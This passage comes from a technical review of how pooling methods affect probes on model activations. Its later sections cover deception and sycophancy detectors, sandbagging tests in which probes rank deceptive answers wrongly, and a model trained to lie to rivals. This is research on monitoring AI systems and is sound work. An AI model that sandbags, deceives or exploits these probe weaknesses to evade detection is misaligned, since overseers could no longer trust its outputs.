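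The benefit of averaging also depends on the content of the tokens. OLMo3-7B-Think, a weaker model, wrongly placed Poolbeg in Ontario. When Qwen3-14B processed texts written by OLMo3, alignment rose at first and then fell as more tokens were averaged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later tokens conflicted with what Qwen3 represents about the subject. Alignment also did not rise steadily when gpt-oss-20B processed texts written by Qwen3-14B.

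### Alignment is not probe accuracy

These figures don't measure how well a probe would work, because alignment depends on all the similarities between examples, while a linear probe needs only one direction that separates the classes.

Suppose activations have 1,000 entries that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a yes-or-no label moves one of them up or down by 2. A probe that reads this entry has an AUROC of 0.998. But the other 999 entries dominate the similarities, so the alignment with a reference that contains only the label is 0.125, regardless of the number of examples.

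If one word in a caption reveals a label, averaging may dilute that word even while it improves the overall match between captions and pictures. The experiment by Wang and colleagues therefore shows that the mean is a better general summary of a generation than one token is, but not that a mean-pooled probe would detect any particular property better.

### Keeping the joint variation that a mean discards

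Averaging a text's activations preserves how strongly each feature appears on average, but not whether two features appear in the same token. *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes a way to keep this information, developed for models that process genetic sequences.

Its example is a protein that attaches to an RNA molecule only if a certain sequence, called a motif, lies inside an unpaired loop. In a simplified version with two tokens, the first entry of each activation detects the motif and the second detects the loop. A molecule that the protein can attach to has the activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), while a molecule with the motif outside the loop has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but multiplying the two entries within each token before averaging gives 0.5 for the first molecule and 0 for the second.

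Covariance pooling does this for every pair of entries. If X is the table of activations for n tokens, the result is

C = XᵀX / n,

a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of entries i and j. Strictly speaking, this isn't a covariance, because the method doesn't subtract the mean first. Goodfire found that subtracting it brought no improvement.

For activations with 8,192 entries, C would have about 67 million entries. The method therefore learns two smaller sets of k directions each, L and R, and computes

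M = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / n,

which has only k² entries. A linear classifier then reads M. With k = 64, it receives 4,096 numbers.

The classifier is linear in M but not in the activations. Apart from the constant, its score is the average over tokens of xₜᵀAxₜ, where A depends on L, R and the classifier's weights. A covariance probe is therefore score pooling with a quadratic score for each token. It can separate the two earlier texts whose activations both average to zero, but it still dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Squaring also worsens the problem of very large activations at the first token.

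In Goodfire's tests on a genomic model called NTv3, covariance pooling gave a 52.9% higher explained variance (R²) than mean pooling when predicting 39 kinds of genomic measurement, and an 8.4% higher area under the curve when predicting 763 labels for gene function. Goodfire describes these as small-scale checks. The gains may not carry over to language, because genes can be far longer than most texts and combinations of features at one position matter for their function.

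### Probes that predict whether a forecast is right

Sarfati and colleagues compared mean, attention and covariance pooling in language models. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to forecast events. It answered questions about the news, wrote out its reasoning and stated a probability that its answer was correct. The probes used activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right.

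Sarfati and colleagues measured calibration error as well as AUROC. They grouped predictions by probability and averaged the gap between the predicted probability and the share of correct answers. If a model gives a group of answers a probability of 70% and half are right, the gap for that group is 0.20.

| Model | Source of the probability | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, 8B | Covariance probe, layer 21 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
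| Forecaster, 8B | Model's own statement | 0.758 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean-pooled probe, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Model's own statement | 0.669 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention probe, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.102 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Model's own statement | 0.691 | 0.255 |

For the forecaster, the covariance probe was no better than the model's own stated probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the probe's probabilities were more accurate. When the model's stated probability was about 0.75, its answers were right only 44% of the time.

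No pooling rule was best in every case. In the forecaster, attention probes separated correct from incorrect outputs about as well as covariance probes but were consistently overconfident. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a covariance probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.790. The table instead shows the mean-pooled probe, which Sarfati and colleagues chose because they considered it more practical. In GLM-4.5-Air, a linear probe at layer 24 had the lowest calibration error, at 0.097.

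The results are weak evidence that joint variation matters in text. Better calibration doesn't require more information, because rescaling a probe's probabilities can improve calibration without changing their order. The probes also differ in size. With k = 64, a covariance probe has about 64 times as many weights as an attention probe with one head, and about 128 times as many as a mean-pooled probe.

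In the forecasting experiments, probes that read only as far as the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, so those results also don't show that the relevant information builds up over the reasoning. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues' last-token probe, applied just before the final answer, reached 0.894 in the original Qwen3-8B and 0.929 in a version with further training, compared with 0.752 and 0.865 for the best confidence measures that used no probe. The model is about to write its answer at that point, so the last token is a natural place for information about that answer.

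### How training decides where a summary sits

Researchers can study where a summary is located more directly in image models, because they can train similar networks to summarise an image in different ways. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes an activation for each. It has no causal masking, so each patch's activation can depend on the whole image. To classify the image, the model needs a single vector. This can be the final activation of an extra token, called a class token, or the mean of the patch activations, which is called global averaging.

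*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, found that classifying images from a class token and from the average of the patch embeddings was about equally accurate. An early attempt at averaging did very poorly, but only because it needed a different learning rate. As in the comparison of sums and means, the effect of a poor training setting could have been mistaken for a flaw in the pooling method.

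In an early study of vision transformers, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes on single patches, using ten labelled images per class. In a model trained with global averaging, a probe on one patch from the highest layers was about as accurate as one on the mean of all the patches. Single-patch probes did poorly when the model had been trained with a class token.

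The way the models are trained plausibly explains the difference. Global averaging gives every patch in the last layer the same training signal, which pushes each one towards holding a summary of the image. When the classifier uses only a class token, the patches can keep local information.

Averaging also revealed a signal in the class-token model. Its single patches did poorly, but the mean over its tokens was as accurate as the class token until the last several layers. The mean stopped improving in those layers, which Raghu and colleagues take as a sign that the class token was gathering information from the patches.

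Later evidence complicates this account. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) applied another class-token model's own classifier, without retraining it, to single patches from the last layer. The classifier was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token, so those patches held much of the information about the whole image. The two models differed in patch size. The classifier had also learned from far more than ten images per class, so it may have found a direction that the probes trained by Raghu and colleagues missed.

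*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares models with different training goals. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden image patches, which rewards local information. DINO learns to give similar outputs for different views of the same image, which rewards a global summary. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for a linear probe on the class token and an attention probe on the patches.

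| Model | Class token (%) | Attention over patches (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, large | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 |
| MAE, base | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| DINO, base | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |

At the same model size, attention over the patches gained 7.9 points in MAE and only 0.5 in DINO. The base version of MAE scores nearly ten points below DINO with a class-token probe, but only 2.2 points below with the attention probe. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) similarly concludes that the class tokens of models trained like MAE fail to gather high-level information that the patches contain.

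A plain average did not recover that information. In the base version of MAE, a probe on the mean over patches scored 66.7%, slightly below the class token. An attention probe with one set of weights reached about 72%, and one with twelve sets reached 75.1%. The gain therefore came from weighting the patches selectively, presumably because many patches show only background. Probe size doesn't explain the gain, since Psomas and colleagues built an attention probe that scored 70.3% with about a quarter as many trainable weights as the class-token probe.

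A model may also store global information in places its designers did not intend. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large vision transformers store it in some patches from uninformative areas, and that these patches have unusually large activations. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. In the largest DINOv2 model, they found that such patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with redundant detail, but not all of the original claims held in other models. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) disagrees about what these patches contain, and links them mainly to background and texture. In either case, their large activations give them extra influence on a mean over patches, so a mean-pooled probe may partly reflect a few unusual patches.

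## Control tests for word counts and text length

Averaging activations brings out signals that many tokens share, such as vocabulary. People describe angry and grateful moments in different words, so a pooled probe can separate the two using word counts, without using anything the model computed from the text as a whole. Text length can also predict the label. Researchers have several control tests for these explanations, but none rules out every alternative.

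### Why a probe on the embeddings only counts words

At the embedding layer, the model looks up a fixed vector e_v for each token v in its vocabulary. If token v occurs c_v times in a text, the sum of the text's vectors is Σ c_v e_v, where Σ adds over the whole vocabulary. A linear probe gives this sum the score

w·(Σ c_v e_v) + b = Σ c_v (w·e_v) + b.

Each token therefore has a fixed score, w·e_v, which the probe multiplies by the number of times the token occurs. This is a bag-of-words classifier, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same score. With mean pooling, the probe uses each token's share of the text instead of its count. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves a similar result for classifiers that pass combined word vectors through a matrix. However long the vectors are, an equivalent classifier needs only one number per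 word for each class.

The probe is a restricted bag-of-words classifier because its word scores can't all be set independently. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 512 entries per vector, 512 weights determine all 4,096 scores. This restriction hardly matters in a small dataset. If the texts contain only 300 different tokens, 512 weights are usually enough to give each token any score.

Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for each position. These vectors add up to the same total in every text of n tokens, so that total can reveal the text's length but not its word order.

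From the first attention block onwards, a token's activation depends on other tokens, so a pooled probe is no longer equivalent to a classifier on word counts. But the residual stream at every later layer still includes the embedding, so a pooled probe at layer 20 may still rely on word counts. A last-token probe at the embedding layer reads only the final token, so it has no access to word counts for the whole text.

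The table lists six controls. The middle column applies when the probe does clearly better than the control.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the embeddings | Word counts, read from the model's own word vectors | Later layers may only put single words into a more readable form |
| Classifier on word counts | Word scores learned from the labelled texts | The model's vectors may already group similar words |
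| Classifier on length | Length alone | Length may matter in combination with vocabulary |
| Same words in shuffled order | Word choice without word order | The model may process jumbled text badly |
| Untrained network | Word identity passing through random layers | The trained word vectors may be enough |
| Network without attention | Each word taken on its own | Removing attention may damage later layers |

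A researcher can also give the training and test sets different vocabularies. A probe that still does well can't be relying on memorised scores for particular words, but it may be using similarities between word vectors.

### Two kinds of sentiment in Gemma 3 1B

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared two labels in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, using mean-pooled activations. The first was plain sentiment, tested with prompts that placed positive or negative adjectives in fixed templates. None of the sentiment words in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts, but a probe on the embeddings still classified every test prompt correctly. No later layer did better, and accuracy fell to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers.

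The probe still worked on the new vocabulary because words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors. A word-count classifier would have no learned weight for an adjective missing from its training data. The embeddings therefore encode information about word meaning, but the perfect score is no evidence that the model's layers compute anything about the sentence.

For the second label, Leung combined the adjective with negation, so "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. No word-count classifier can get all four right, whether it sums or averages the word scores. It would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" to rank the plain adjectives correctly, and "terrible" above "wonderful" to rank the negated ones correctly.

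Accuracy on 64 test prompts started at chance and reached the ceiling by layer 8:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

Accuracy from guessing on 64 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the first clear rise comes at layer 4. Probes that Leung trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance, so the rise doesn't come from the probe's ability to fit noise.

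Leung points out that the curve shows where the combined label becomes readable but doesn't identify which parts of the model combine the words. The combined label is also a fairly simple kind of computed meaning, since a classifier that counted pairs of neighbouring words could learn that "not wonderful" is negative if that pair appeared in its training data.

### Moral judgements with new words

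*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a harder test, using 200 pairs of sentences that differ in one or two mild words. In one pair, someone lies to their parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The probes used mean-pooled activations from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

Swapping one word to flip the label makes that word a clue, so testing whether word counts can separate the pairs at all isn't very informative. Reblitz-Richardson instead trained on three types of pair and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of its swapped words with the other three. Over the four possible splits, the probe averaged 84.8% accuracy and a word-count classifier averaged 59.8%.

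The probe must therefore have used more than memorised scores for the swapped words. But "protect", "safe" and "innocent" may have similar vectors, as may "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", and a word-count classifier can't use such similarities. A probe on the embeddings, trained and tested on the same splits, would test this. In early training the most accurate layers settled in the middle of the network, which is some evidence that the later layers contribute.

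### Baselines that see only the text

The usual text-only baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which are word counts weighted toward words found in few texts. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used this baseline to detect ten emotions in short descriptions of events. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used it to detect unsafe requests, and counting short runs of characters worked better than counting words. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used it to detect sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user.

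| Task | Model | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten emotions (accuracy) | Llama-3.2-3B | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Unsafe requests, XSTest (AUROC) | Four base models | 0.728 | 0.878 to 0.931 |
| Unsafe requests, OR-Bench (AUROC) | Same four | 0.640 | 0.669 to 0.840 |
| Sycophantic replies (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 and 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 higher |
| Sycophantic replies (AUROC) | Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |

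The emotion probes used mean pooling. On the embeddings, the probe reached 54.5%, almost the same as the word-count classifier, as the equivalence suggests. Guessing gives 10%, so word counts alone account for about 83% of the best probe's improvement over chance. How much the model adds also depends on which emotions are being compared. In a separate test on pairs of emotions, the probe beat word counts by 10.5 points at telling "furious" from "grateful", but was 1.1 points worse at telling "afraid" from "terrified".

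Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of each request. XSTest is built to have the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each test fold held out a safe type of request together with its unsafe counterpart, so no probe was trained on one and tested on the other. The probes' large lead on XSTest therefore can't come from the alarming words alone.

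A probe's advantage over the text depends partly on the test set. When Tsatsos applied the same probes to OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default cut-off, they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful.

Last-token probes need a text baseline as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, with over 98% accuracy. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% on the same data. The probes did badly on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on test data from the same sources as its training data but detected only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench.

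Some probes pass these control tests more convincingly. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-statistics classifier on the same synthetic messages as their probes. It did much worse than their attention probe on test datasets from other sources.

Even a clear lead over word counts can overstate what the layers add, because the probe starts with vectors shaped by the model's training, while the word-count classifier has to learn about every word from the labelled texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text reached an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a probe that scored 0.88 would beat the first result but not the second. A probe on the embeddings also starts with trained vectors, so comparing it with a probe on a later layer is a fairer test of what the layers in between contribute.

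### Length alone, and an early surprise

The simplest length control ranks texts by token or character count. Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.508 on XSTest by ranking on character count, so length barely predicts the label in that dataset. This check matters most for sum-pooled probes, whose scores depend directly on length.

If a label applies mainly to very short and very long texts, a simple ranking by length will miss the connection between length and label. Grouping texts into length ranges avoids this problem. If length does predict the label, a researcher can check whether the probe still works among texts of similar length.

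Averages can also reveal sentence length, a result that surprised Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They averaged fixed word vectors from word2vec, an older method, over Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words. From each average, a classifier predicted which of eight length ranges the sentence belonged to. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, depending on the size of the vectors, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range.

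A probe can predict sentence length from averaged word vectors, probably because the averages of longer sentences have smaller norms. Differences in word choice explain little of the probe's accuracy, which fell only slightly when Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one. The entries of word vectors vary around roughly zero, so positive and negative values cancel more completely as more words enter the average. If d entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average of n vectors has a norm of about √(d/n). With 300 entries, the norm is about 7.7 for a 5-word sentence and 2.4 for a 50-word one.

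This result is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a mean-pooled linear probe had an AUROC of 0.5 for length, because the classifier in this experiment was a neural network with a hidden layer. Such a network can respond to the size of a vector regardless of its direction, which a linear probe can't do. In a real model, however, a linear probe can still detect length from the very large activation at the first token.

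### Shuffling the words

Shuffling the words within each text keeps the length and the word counts but destroys the order. At the embedding layer, this leaves the pooled vector unchanged if the tokens stay the same. At a later layer, a researcher can shuffle both the training and the test texts, compute new activations and train a new probe. If the new probe does as well as the original, the label doesn't require word order, and the original score is no evidence that the model combines words into a larger meaning.

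Adi and colleagues found that a classifier given an averaged sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence could tell which word came first 70% of the time, even though averaging fixed vectors discards order. Without the sentence vector, accuracy was only about 3 points lower. Shuffling the words in each sentence reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, because it had mostly learned that some words usually precede others in English.

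Accuracy can also drop after shuffling because jumbled text is unlike the model's training data, which makes the model's vectors less informative in general. This happened when Adi and colleagues tested skip-thought, a model trained to turn a sentence into a vector from which it could predict the neighbouring sentences. Shuffling cut the accuracy of length prediction from 82.1% to 68.2%, even though it doesn't change how many words a sentence has.

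Partial shuffling can show how much of a probe's score depends on the word order within short phrases. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) divides written reasoning into blocks of n words and shuffles the blocks, keeping the word order within each block. The study gave the shuffled reasoning to a language model and did not train a linear probe, but the same method could be used with one. Suppose a probe scores 0.70 with single words shuffled, 0.85 with three-word blocks shuffled and 0.88 with whole sentences shuffled. Keeping three-word blocks intact would then recover 0.15 of the 0.18 difference, so most of what word order within sentences contributes would come from short phrases.

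### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats an analysis on networks with random weights to look for false positives. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found "brain activity" that appeared to predict human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

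One of its tests used sentiment probes trained on averaged BERT activations from 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the network. Results trended upward in later layers, so a larger test might find a difference.

Random networks do well because they still give different words different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with which label. Similar inputs also stay similar after passing through random layers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives this explanation of why its feature search scored 0.60 to 0.68 in three untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which studies probes that detect memorised passages, an untrained network accounted for about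 three fifths of the average effect.

Randomising everything also destroys the trained embeddings, so a trained model can beat this control through its word vectors alone. The salmon paper therefore ran a second test that randomised only the blocks of Pythia-160m and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the averaged activations of their names. The embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model did better than that. But a trained layer could beat random blocks just by preserving information from the embeddings that random blocks damage. It must also beat the embeddings to show that it adds information.

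### SimpleStories without attention

Removing attention tests more directly whether a probe needs context. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about two million short English stories, each with a specified theme, topic, style and narrative feature, such as a twist ending. They trained small language models on the stories, then trained probes to recover these four labels from the activations of a whole story.

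The probes were repeated on versions of the largest model, which has 35 million parameters, with attention switched off or with all weights reinitialised. The versions without attention kept 50% to 80% of the relative accuracy, and the reinitialised ones kept about 40%. These figures aren't corrected for guessing, but each label has more than 20 possible values, so guessing would rarely be right.

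Without attention, a token's activation can't depend on the other words in the story. The probe's score is then an average of fixed word scores, as at the embedding layer, except that the feed-forward blocks can change each word's vector first. The result of 50% to 80% is therefore a rough estimate of how well the probe can do from vocabulary alone. It may be too low, because the later blocks were trained with attention and received unfamiliar inputs without it. A large contribution from vocabulary is unsurprising, since topics such as pirates and dinosaurs have distinctive words.

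Finke and colleagues also compared three pooling rules, which did not include the sum. They found the plain mean subpar, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax pooling often put most of its weight on a single token. The best by far was "weighted pooling", which weights each activation a by a·p, where p is a learned direction, before averaging.

These weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Because each token's weight depends on its activation, its contribution to the score is quadratic in that activation, as in covariance pooling. So the advantage over the mean may come partly from this extra flexibility rather than from filtering out uninformative tokens.

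### When words are part of the meaning

Word content is part of a text's meaning, so a probe that relies on it isn't necessarily flawed. A request that mentions ransomware is more likely to be dangerous than one that doesn't, and a monitor should use that fact. The monitor's usefulness depends on whether it works on new data and whether a text classifier would work just as well.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text baseline. The baselines include word counts and simple features such as question length and the number of capitalised words. The paper reports the probe's lead over the strongest baseline in percentage points. This lead is a better measure than the lead over guessing, but it depends on how strong the text baseline is.

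When the label describes the text itself, a probe that outperforms a text baseline shows that the model has made the information easier to extract, as the layers of an image classifier do. The sycophancy study concludes that its probes capture some structure "not recoverable from text alone", but its baseline used only word counts, and a stronger text classifier might have done as well as the probes.

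When a label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a question or invent an answer, the question's wording may predict much of the label, since some questions are hard for every model. A useful further control would be to predict one model's errors from another model's activations. If that worked equally well, the probe would probably be detecting difficult questions rather than anything specific to the model that made the errors.

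## Tests that change the text or the tokens being read

Control tests check whether a probe's score has a simpler explanation. Researchers can also vary one thing, such as the format of a text or the tokens the probe reads, and measure how the score changes. Much of this work is on deception probes, and several experiments build on a detector that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025.

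### Apollo Research's deception detector

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the detector for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which reused the method, describes the training data. An opening instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then insert a statement of fact as the model's reply. Each statement appears once under each instruction. The probe trains on each token of the reply as a separate example and predicts which instruction came before the reply.

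The probe does not read the last five tokens of each reply, so the text it reads might end at "The blue whale is the", which could continue with "largest" or "smallest". This text therefore contains the same words in both classes, and a classifier on word counts would do no better than chance. Any difference in the activations must come from attention to the instruction.

Bajwa and Poesio explain that the detector scores every token of the reply in a new text and averages the scores. It uses activations from layer 22 of 80. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests of strategic deception, including 0.964 on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

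However, the training label is the instruction, not whether the reply is a lie. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained similar probes on pooled activations from inserted replies that gave no answer to the question. None of these replies was more of a lie than another, but the probes separated the two instructions. In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully anyway, but a probe with Apollo's instructions flagged the answer as deceptive.

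### The same answers in a fixed sentence

Apollo also released the test answers that Llama-3.3-70B had written. A 2026 replication attempt ran them through five smaller models and trained new probes on the role-playing answers. It then tested the probes on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so honest answers usually got higher deception scores than sandbagged ones.

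One possible cause was the format of the answers. The role-playing answers are free dialogue, while the sandbagging answers contain written reasoning and tags that mark their parts. A follow-up experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested this by replacing each sandbagging answer with the words "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the original had chosen. The prompt and the label stayed the same.

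The experiment used two pooling rules, one averaging activations over the whole answer and the other over only its final four tokens. Each rule had its own probe, trained on 287 role-playing answers and then applied unchanged to both versions of 912 sandbagging answers. The author chose the four-token window using another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and fixed the procedure before running the test.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
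|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one probe's AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the other's by 0.192. The experiment's main measure is the gap between these two changes, which is 0.400 when calculated from unrounded values. The gap would be zero if the new format had affected both probes equally. To estimate the uncertainty, the author drew 912 answers at random with replacement, recalculated all four AUROCs, and repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval for the gap is 0.350 to 0.448.

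The author later found that the code had started a new message in some training examples instead of continuing the existing one. Correcting this left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.395.

This was not a replication of Apollo's detector, and the two designs differ in nearly every choice that matters for pooling:

| | Apollo's detector | Llama-3.2-3B experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | The same statements under two instructions | Role-playing answers with different wording |
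| Training examples | Single tokens, without the last five | One average per answer |
| Tokens read in the sandbagging test | The answer without its reasoning | The whole answer, or its final four tokens |
| Score of a text | Average of token scores | Score of the average, scaled to length 1 |

Scoring the tokens and then averaging the scores usually gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring the average. This doesn't hold in the last row, where the averages are scaled to length 1. The scaling divides each text's score by a different number, which can change the ranking.

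### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.221 means a deceptive answer outscores an honest one in only 22.1% of pairs. Multiplying every score by −1 would raise the AUROC to 0.779, so the probe still separates the classes fairly well, but in the wrong order.

The fixed sentence made neither probe useful. With whole-answer averaging, it raised the AUROC from 0.279 below chance to 0.072 below, which removed most of the separation between honest and deceptive answers. With the final four tokens, it turned a weak ranking in the right direction into a slightly stronger one in the wrong direction.

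Reversing the scores isn't a practical repair either, since nobody can know that a probe needs reversing without labelled examples from the new data.

Jayabahu uses a simple game to show how a probe's ranking can reverse. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. If it tracks the answer, it will rank the true bit backwards in conversations with a rival, where the two always differ.

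In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the bit was clearly available in the activations, even though the first probe's result had seemed to show that it was absent.

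Something similar may have happened between role-playing and sandbagging. A feature that correlates with deception in free dialogue may correlate with honesty in multiple-choice answers, but the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B doesn't identify such a feature.

### What the fixed-sentence experiment leaves open

The edit removed the reasoning along with the format. The original labels were based partly on that reasoning, so a "deceptive" label may no longer describe anything in the new sentence. Only the prompt and the chosen option can still distinguish the two classes. In an earlier test on the exploratory models, removing just the tags didn't meaningfully improve whole-answer averaging, so the tags alone probably don't explain the reversal.

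Any of the four results could also partly reflect the subject of the questions. Most honest answers were to questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, and most deceptive ones were to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A score based only on a question's source had an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, which counts against this explanation, but those comparisons included only 21 deceptive MMLU answers and 29 honest WMDP answers.

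The experiment uses only one replacement sentence, which always puts the answer near the end, and its confirmatory test uses only one Llama model. In the exploratory work, the sentence raised the whole-answer AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect in Gemma 2 9B. The interval also treats the two probes as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the gap would vary if they were retrained on other examples.

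The most important limitation for pooling is that each rule had its own probe, so the opposite changes may come from the tokens read in the test, the direction learned in training, or both. Applying each probe to both sets of tokens would help separate these causes.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes with different instructions, statements, layers and choices of tokens, such as the first five tokens of the reply or all but the last ten. The choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in AUROC in Gemma 2 9B and 0.3% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the instructions explained about 71% in both. These percentages describe average effects, so they don't necessarily contradict the finding that the choice of tokens matters. If a choice of tokens helps with one kind of text and hurts with another, as the fixed sentence did, the two effects cancel in the average and become part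 of the unexplained variance, which was 23.6% in Gemma.

### Where a shared template puts the evidence

Bajwa and Poesio's probes for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B are a cleaner example of a template's effect. Each reply had almost the same wording, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and ended with either the user's mistaken answer or the correct one. The classes therefore differed mainly at the end, where, according to the algebra, a last-token probe should do better than a probe on the mean.

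On arithmetic claims, which use the same template, the best last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.879, and both mean-pooled probes ranked below all the others. On high-stakes requests, where the evidence is spread over a conversation, the better mean-pooled probe outperformed the last-token probes, reaching 0.774 on new conversations compared with about 0.69.

In their deception experiments, the last token was often a different kind of token in training than in testing. Following Apollo, they cut five words from the end of each training statement, so the last training token was often in the middle of a sentence, such as "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The test answers were complete, so their last token came at the end of a finished sentence. Logistic regression on the last token fell from an AUROC of 0.996 on familiar data to 0.571 on new data, compared with a fall from 1.000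 to 0.722 for the mean. The change of position may have contributed, although a last-token probe based on the difference between class averages still reached 0.696.

### Changing the instruction but not the answer

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) changed only the instruction that follows a text. They gave each model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the final layer's activation just before the model replied. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. They trained it with the instruction "Answer Yes or No" and tested it with other instructions.

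When the prompt asked for a letter instead of "Yes" or "No", the original probe did about as well as one retrained for the new format, with an AUROC within 0.009 on average. Changing the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.650, while a retrained probe reached 0.805. In a similar test on whether a reply was safe, the original probe fell to 0.480 and a retrained one reached 0.881. In these last two tests, the activations still contained the information, but the original probe's direction no longer detected it reliably.

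Jang and colleagues traced the loss to a small number of directions. They subtracted the activations for the same text under two instructions, found the directions that recurred in these differences (typically eight), and removed them from the probe. This step needs no labels showing which answers are correct. On the negated question, which they hadn't used to find the directions, removing the directions brought the AUROC from 0.650 back to 0.802.

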